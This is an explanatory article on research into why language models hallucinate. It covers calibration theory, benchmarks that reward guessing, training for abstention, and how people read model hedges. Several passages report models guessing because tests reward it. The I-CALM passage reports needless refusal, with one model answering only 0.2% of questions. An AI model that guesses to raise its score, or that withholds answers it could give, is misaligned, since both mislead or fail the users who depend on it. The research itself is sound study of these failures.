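A report about tree felling in Nashik may appear in a model's training text once, or never. A model that has not learned the details could say so, but it often makes up an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if it learns only from true ones, and the tests developers use afterwards reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

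### Producing true text and recognising it

A model can repeat mistakes from its training text. Kalai and colleagues rule out this cause by assuming that all the training text is true. They then compare producing text with judging whether a text is valid. Their judging test uses only plausible texts. Half are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random. An honest "I don't know" counts as valid.

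Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, the model counts as calling a text valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it labels wrongly, and V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

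The proof covers the two ways of misjudging a text. In the first case, the model gives an error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model produces this one more than twice as often as the test contains it. In the second case, the model gives a valid text a probability of 1/E or less. In a calibrated model, such low-probability texts make up the same share of the output as of the training text. At most V of them are valid, so the valid ones fill at most V/E of the output, and the rest of that share must be false.

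Suppose a model has to state Dora's birthday, which its training text never mentions, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the cut-off, so the model, when used as a judge, classifies them all as false. This is wrong for the half of the test that consists of the true date, so its misjudgement rate is 0.5. No date's probability is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

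A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. If the training text gives a date 70% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. But it abstains 100% of the time, compared with 30% in the training text, so δ is 0.7 and the bound drops below zero.

Pretraining discourages this escape. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the cut-off together would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Training that settles at an optimum should therefore remove most of the gap, if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

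### Facts without a pattern

The bound implies more errors when the texts are harder to judge. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to recognise misspelled words and rarely produces them. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, compares learning them to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. No program could learn to do that for a new pet, however many photographs it had seen.

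A model will be asked about some people its training text never mentions. We can estimate how often with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, called the Good–Turing estimate. If we remove a random mention from the training text, the person it names disappears from the text only if they were mentioned just once. The share of mentions that name someone mentioned just once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will name someone new.

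Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with their bound in a theorem about arbitrary facts. It assumes, in addition to error-free training text, that:

- each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to all other questions
- there is only one way to write each answer
- the N training examples are independent draws from the same mix of questions that the model will face later

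Let s be the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question anywhere in the training set, and let E now be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people it mentions only once. Then s is 0.2, 2/E is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third term is 0.015. A calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to 7.7%. With 10,000 statements, the theorem guarantees nothing. So the papers' rule of thumb, that 20% of facts appearing once means a hallucination rate of at least 20%, holds only approximately and only for very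 large training sets.

The theorem doesn't imply that a model must make errors on facts it saw only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it sees, including those it sees once, and guesses only about people missing from its training text. In the large example, its error rate would be at most about 20%. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts the model never saw. As the supplement explains, training cannot depend on the birthday of a person the text leaves out, so the result would be the same if someone picked those birthdays at random after training.

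Real training text breaks most of the assumptions. It contains errors and many wordings of each fact, which should raise the model's error rate. Some facts that look arbitrary are also partly predictable. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely agree with the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

Models can still make many errors when the share of such facts is low. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But models are notorious for making up references, even though books and articles also tend to appear many times, on web pages, in reference lists and in catalogues. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

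Counting letters is another task on which errors may come from the model itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes text as tokens that may each contain several letters, so it does not receive the spelling directly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

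### Tests that make guessing pay

A pretrained model learns to imitate text, and that task doesn't train it to stay silent when it lacks a fact. Post-training could teach it to, but this happens less than one might expect.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero, while the best guess has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing always has the higher expected score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" every time.

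Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, and an unhelpful one scores 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably count as unhelpful.

OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

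The proof that guessing raises a model's expected benchmark score is trivial, but it is less certain how far this explains the behaviour of actual models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores, so models come to do whatever the benchmarks reward. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had used different tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that a company can train a model to abstain more even while accuracy dominates the rankings.

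### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old way to discourage guessing, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. They also want developers to add open rubrics to well-known benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention.

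They state the rule as a reward for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores t, the confidence threshold derived earlier. This is the penalty rule on a different scale. If t is 0.75, for instance, abstaining scores 0.75, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

To test the idea, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The results below are percentages from the runs without a stated rubric. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or two.

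| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But with an open rubric and a penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised all four models' scores: Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, Grok's from 0.22 to 0.26 and Claude's from 0.14 to 0.17.

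Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself and would have happened even if the models had not been told about it. If the answers in the table are scored with the same penalty, the check raises every score there too. Telling the models about the penalty had a separate benefit. Even without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Under the open rubric, the check also raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points when errors carried no penalty. But here Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small gain therefore shows that a second attempt helps, but not whether abstaining does.

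Telling a model to guess also shows how many correct answers it withholds when it abstains. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right under the ordinary instructions and 46% when told that only right answers counted, so it had been withholding a fair number. In a separate run, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions under the ordinary instructions and 1.5% when told to guess, but its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been right to decline.

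All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the check, so a program that never answered would have beaten them.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could do very well on tests that state their scoring rules and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. A test that doesn't state its rules could measure whether a model treats a question about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym, although someone would have to decide how serious each error is.

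### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Several theorems seem to show the opposite, including one by two of the researchers behind OpenAI's claim. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a hallucination.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the true answer. Its proof uses a standard construction from the theory of computation: for any program that returns some output for every question, it defines a "truth" that differs from the program's output, so the program is wrong. "I don't know" also differs from the true answer, so this definition counts an honest abstention as a hallucination. The theorem shows that no program can answer every possible question correctly, which is consistent with Boris declining when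 he does not know.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of the result on facts seen once, for a setting without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper using the same framework, explains that they use an unusual definition of fact, which covers any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true sentence absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a set of errors, which can be actual falsehoods.

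Their own theorem applies to calibrated models, so a developer must give up calibration to remove the errors. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it says "I don't know" much more often than people do when they write about, for example, birthdays. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters to a user, which is that every answer it gives with full confidence is right.

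So a text predictor must make errors and no program can answer everything, but a system that may decline to answer can still avoid falsehoods. It is unclear how many right answers it must withhold to do so. The database avoids errors by answering very few questions. A general-purpose model has to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and with the confidence signals measured so far, that means withholding many good ones. OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori. OpenAI notes that this is an easy case, because a model that knows some Māori has to judge its confidence on each question.

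### Training on "I don't know"

The most direct remedy is to show a model examples of admitting ignorance. In methods such as R-Tuning (2024), developers first ask the model a set of training questions. They label the questions it gets wrong with "I don't know" and then fine-tune the model on the labeled set.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that these labels reflect what one version of the model knew. Suppose a model cannot name the architect of a bridge, so its developers label that question "I don't know". If later training includes the architect's name, the label will teach the model to withhold something it has learned. If later training makes it forget another fact, the old label for that fact will teach it to answer confidently when it no longer knows. Developers therefore have to repeat the questioning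 whenever the model changes, which is expensive.

Zhang and colleagues applied R-Tuning to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, 29.0% of the trained models' answers were wrong. For comparison, they discarded the original models' answers with the highest semantic entropy until the same share of questions remained. This filtering worked better than R-Tuning on these tests, with only 23.6% of the remaining answers wrong.

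### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because it scores whatever the current model does. The usual reward for factual questions depends only on whether the answer is right, so it has the same defect as the benchmarks. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), have the model state a confidence q with its answer, and add a term for how good that number is:

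reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score from earlier. If the answer's true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The first part, p², does not depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it says 30%, and −0.27 if it says 90%. Because p² grows with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it can be honest about its confidence without giving up accuracy.

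This last property depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no lower limit. If the reward were c plus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, a model with an even chance of being right could expect 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately false answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0. Under the squared rule, the false answer also earns 0, but the honest answer earns 0.25 on average.

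Damani and colleagues report that training with their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse. Calibration was also better on kinds of questions not included in the training.

Training a model to state its confidence does not always go this well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an attempt to make the stated confidence of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, more accurate by fine-tuning it on examples instead of using rewards. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than before, but a user can't pick out the correct answers when nearly all of them have the same confidence. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained in the same way used 14 different values, and a user who relied only on answers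 that met a confidence threshold of 0.75 would have gained slightly.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses a reward that needs no correct answers. The model invents tasks that it believes it can or cannot do. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of whether its judgements matched its own earlier claims rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, a relative gain of 28%. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56% to 63%.

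The outside result is more informative because the training rewards agreement rather than truth. A model that called every task feasible eight times out of eight would get the full reward. Kale and Dhami saw the models drift towards very simple or very complicated tasks on which agreement was easy, and had to filter those tasks out.

### Rewarding abstention

Other methods reward the decision to abstain. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the rule derived earlier, this should lead a model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. When Zhang and colleagues trained their three models this way, an average of 26.9% of the models' answers were wrong. When the original models were filtered by semantic entropy to answer the same share of questions, 31.3% of their answers were wrong.

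TruthRL's advantage over the semantic entropy filter came from correctly answering more of the questions it didn't decline. The two methods were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter removed.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models purely for accuracy and used a probe afterwards to choose which answers to discard. At the same coverage as TruthRL, 26.0% of the answers were wrong. The difference from TruthRL is small, and TruthRL did better in some comparisons, but with a probe an operator can raise the threshold for medical questions and lower it for quiz questions without retraining the model.

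TruthRL offers much less control. Zhang and colleagues also trained two more versions, with abstention rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. If the models maximized their expected reward, the first would answer only when more than 75% sure and the second whenever more than 25% sure, so the second would answer far more questions. In eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered differed by less than 5 percentage points across all three versions. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure subjects, the share fell from 46% with the highest reward for abstaining to 38% with the lowest, when it should have risen.

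These models are all small, and larger ones may respond better to such rewards. Even so, the comparison shows that a fall in hallucinations is easy to misread. Training meant to teach a model the limits of its knowledge may mainly improve its answers, which is useful but is not the same as teaching it to recognize those limits.

### Training and instructions that backfire

In AbstentionBench (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that should not be answered directly, such as those with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, and this happened even in mathematics and science, where such models get the most practice. One likely reason is that nearly all practice problems for reasoning have a solution, so training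 rarely rewards a model for reporting that a problem has none.

Training on people's preferences can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared successive versions of four small open models. From the first stage of post-training to the preference stage, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities corrected most of this, and ranking answers by confidence still showed which were more likely to be correct nearly as well as before.

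The opposite failure is needless refusal. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models factual questions and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It then required a best guess for every question a model had declined, to see how many it would have got right. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. It withheld 88% of its likely wrong answers, but also 53% of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, so it avoided nearly all errors but was useless.

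Zong and colleagues got a better balance by also asking the model for a confidence figure, telling it the score for each outcome and adding a few principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and withheld 19% of its right answers. Of the answers it gave, 36% were wrong, down from 53% with no instructions. For this model, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better, leaving 32% wrong with the same share of questions answered.

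A model that abstains more after reading a rule may be responding to the wording rather than the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests for this in twelve versions of small open models, using the open rubrics proposed by Kalai and colleagues. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

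Some decisions were inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, since its chance of being right has not changed. On average, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. The models also made little use of the threshold when told how likely their answer was to be right, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

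The same paper describes an attempt to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for brevity also sharply raised the share it answered.

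When software outside the models applied the threshold to recalibrated P(True) values, the models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended: 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This works only if the recalibration suits the questions. With recalibration based on ordinary trivia, the system did worse on questions about more obscure subjects, at a threshold of 0.75, than one that never answered.

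The twelve versions had at most 8 billion parameters. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the threshold rose, so larger models can follow a stated rule to some extent. But they still answered too often when errors were heavily penalized.

### How often frontier models guess

An error rate on its own can mislead, because a model may make few errors by knowing a lot or by declining a lot. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, therefore looks only at the questions a model fails to get right, and defines the hallucination rate as the share of these that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Applied to the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, this measure gives a very different ranking from accuracy:

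| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | about 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | about 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | about 48% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers, but when it did not have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-5-mini gave the fewest right answers, partly because it declined most often. When Kalai and colleagues told it and o4-mini to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right (21.8% against 20.2%). When it could decline, 57% of the answers it gave were still wrong, so a user who gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each error would have lost points overall by relying on it.

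These figures do not measure how often chatbots are wrong in daily use. SimpleQA consists of hard questions about single facts, and OpenAI notes that some models get nearly all of them right, probably by searching the web. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI also estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which matters much more for a model that gets 4% wrong than for one that gets 28% wrong.

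The models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones are not always more willing to admit ignorance. Of the UtilityBench questions that a model should decline, GPT-5.6 Sol declined fewer than GPT-5 did. Both benchmarks sort replies into right, wrong and declined. A reply such as "I would guess 1912, but I'm not certain" fits none of these groups well, and Kalai and colleagues say that future tests should be able to score such hedged answers.

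## How confidence is put into words and how people read it

A hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912, but I'm not certain" gives the user an answer and a warning. The warning helps only if the model hedges when it is unsure and doesn't when it is sure, and if the user infers about the right amount of doubt from the hedge. Researchers have measured both how models express doubt and how people interpret it, and found that information is lost at each step.

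### Matching the words to the doubt

A model expresses faithful uncertainty if the doubt in its words matches the doubt in its own answer probabilities. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this. They split a reply into separate claims and compare two numbers for each. A claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the reply. To find the model's confidence in the claim, they ask the question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict it. The score for the whole reply is

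faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "Australia is in the southern hemisphere. I think its capital is Canberra, but I'm not sure," and then generates 20 new answers. It states the first claim flatly and no new answer contradicts it, so decisiveness and confidence are both 1. Eight of the new answers name another capital, so the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.6. If readers take the hedge to mean a probability of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.1, and the reply scores 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95. Without the hedge, the gap would be 0.4 and the score 0.8. If the model hedged both claims this way, the score would be 0.7, because the measure also penalises needless doubt.

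The faithfulness score does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A model that is asked for the capital of Australia 20 times and answers "Sydney" every time, without hedging, is perfectly faithful even though it is wrong. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove.

Some researchers think faithful uncertainty is more attainable than spotting every error because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A model may have no internal signal of which obscure facts are true, but to express its doubt faithfully, it only has to put its own uncertainty into suitable words. A developer can check whether it has done so by asking the question again, without knowing the right answer.

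The argument shows that the goal is well defined and measurable, but reaching it is harder because the wording of a single answer has to reflect the doubt revealed by 20. In Ackerman's games, the internal signals that guided models' choices were weak. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, instead of drawing on its own uncertainty.

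If a model can report its confidence faithfully, the user also gets the answers that a cautious system would withhold. The two-level system from the earlier example could give her its 40 doubtful answers, about 21 of them right, with a hedge on each. Checking these is often quicker than searching from scratch. The system's confidence must still be calibrated, since a faithful report of misplaced confidence will mislead her.

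### How well hedges follow doubt

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models in 2024 on two sets of factual questions. They gave every level of confidence equal weight when averaging the faithfulness scores, so a model that states everything flatly scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, the best model, Gemini Ultra, reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure subjects. Even then, its hedges were only weakly related to its confidence.

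A score of 0.5 is easy to beat. A model that worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, although its hedges would give the reader no information. The average score can therefore rise because a model hedges more, even if it doesn't hedge in better places.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a much wider test, with 16 models and ten sets of questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 when the researchers picked the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions. The prompt's exact wording mattered little. More elaborate strategies, such as worked examples or step-by-step instructions, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

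The paper takes its name from its remedy, a longer instruction written by another language model. The instruction describes the system as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, such instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With the hedging phrases alone, both models reached 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the improvement came from showing them how to hedge. Hedging every answer equally would also score 0.75, so these averages cannot establish that the models became better at recognizing which answers they were unsure of.

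Liu and colleagues also tested whether methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy would make a model's wording more faithful. Simple rescaling of the probabilities changed scores by between −0.04 and +0.09. Two more complex methods cut GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13. The size of those falls is hard to interpret because some levels of confidence were probably missing from the data. If every level were equally represented, even the worst possible wording would score about 0.2. Still, these results give no evidence that correcting a model's confidence numbers also corrects its language.

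### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

These tests judge hedges by how people read them. A model might use "probably" differently from most people but consistently, so that a regular user could learn what it means. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

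For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase, again measuring confidence by repeated answers. If a model uses "probably" in 50 sentences and its average confidence in them is 0.7, then "probably" means 0.7 for that model on that task. They then checked how well this figure predicted the model's confidence in new sentences containing the phrase. Depending on the model, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same task, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different task. For many of the models, a phrase stood for higher confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate. With such a model, a user who had learned what "probably" meant in easy science questions would overestimate the model's confidence when it used the word in hard trivia.

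Different phrases also stood for much the same confidence. Within a task, the standard deviation of the phrases' values was 8% to 29% of their mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at the bottom of this range, so if its phrases had a mean of 0.8, they would typically lie about 0.06 from it. The phrases' values varied this little even though the models' confidence generally ranged from near 0 to 1 on each task.

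For each task, Liu and Cohan ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's phrases by confidence. The rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.86 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the phrases, but only 0.39 when it was left out. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can learn something from whether these models hedge at all, but much less from whether they write "probably" or "possibly".

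MetaFaith-style instructions made the phrases even harder to distinguish in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried them on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. One would expect this if the instructions raise faithfulness scores partly by making a model hedge moderately everywhere.

### What readers take from an answer

Most chatbots do not display a probability, so readers have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence its text conveys to readers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose the questions from school and professional examinations and trivia quizzes to cover a wide range of model confidence.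 Of the participants, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations.

The other 179 saw versions in which the model began by writing that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence. To simulate a model that hedges appropriately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. The table compares the model's confidence with the readers' estimates.

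| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the examination questions. The data did not show that readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were any better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

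Matched wording recovered more than half of the lost discrimination for two of the models and about a third for PaLM 2. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. But the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65 when averaged over all the boundaries they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. It is encouraging that three levels of wording were enough for this improvement, because models are poor at distinguishing finer levels of confidence.

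Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but did not help them judge whether it was right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. For some questions, participants saw only a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Confidence was lowest with bare statements, higher with short explanations, and highest with long ones. Participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

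*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment, also found that supporting text can make people more confident in wrong judgements. People judged claims with the help of a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less confident with explanations alone than with retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

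### From reading a hedge to acting on it

A reader who recognises a doubtful answer may not be able to find a better one. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues had participants choose their own answer after seeing the model's. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate, because they had little relevant knowledge of their own.

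People did answer more accurately in an experiment that let them look elsewhere. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either a first-person one such as "I'm not sure, but" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but", depending on the group.

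People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the gain came from people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This leaves open whether first-person wording is better, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

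Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The system was also wrong half the time, so almost any prompt to look elsewhere should help. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly send people to check correct answers, which would waste time and perhaps reduce trust. The experiment is good evidence that a hedge can make people less credulous, but it cannot show how well they use hedges that indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues addressed that question.

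The two results fit together if a hedge works mainly as a reason to consult something else. Hedges would then need to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and the reader would need a better source to check. For example, "I'm not sure" is more useful to a patient with a reliable medical website open than to someone answering from memory. However, both experiments used set questions, and each used either older models or an invented one. People who have used a chatbot every day for a year may read its hedges differently, for example by learning to skip them.

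### Whether people want to hear doubts

A developer may object that users prefer decisive answers. As Yona and colleagues describe this objection in their 2026 paper, constant hedging is tiresome and can look like incompetence, especially in fast work such as programming, and post-training produces decisive models partly because users prefer them. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that user preferences also led to the explanations that misled their participants, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The lower confidence that Kim and colleagues measured after first-person hedges helped accuracy, but a company competing for users may see it as a loss.

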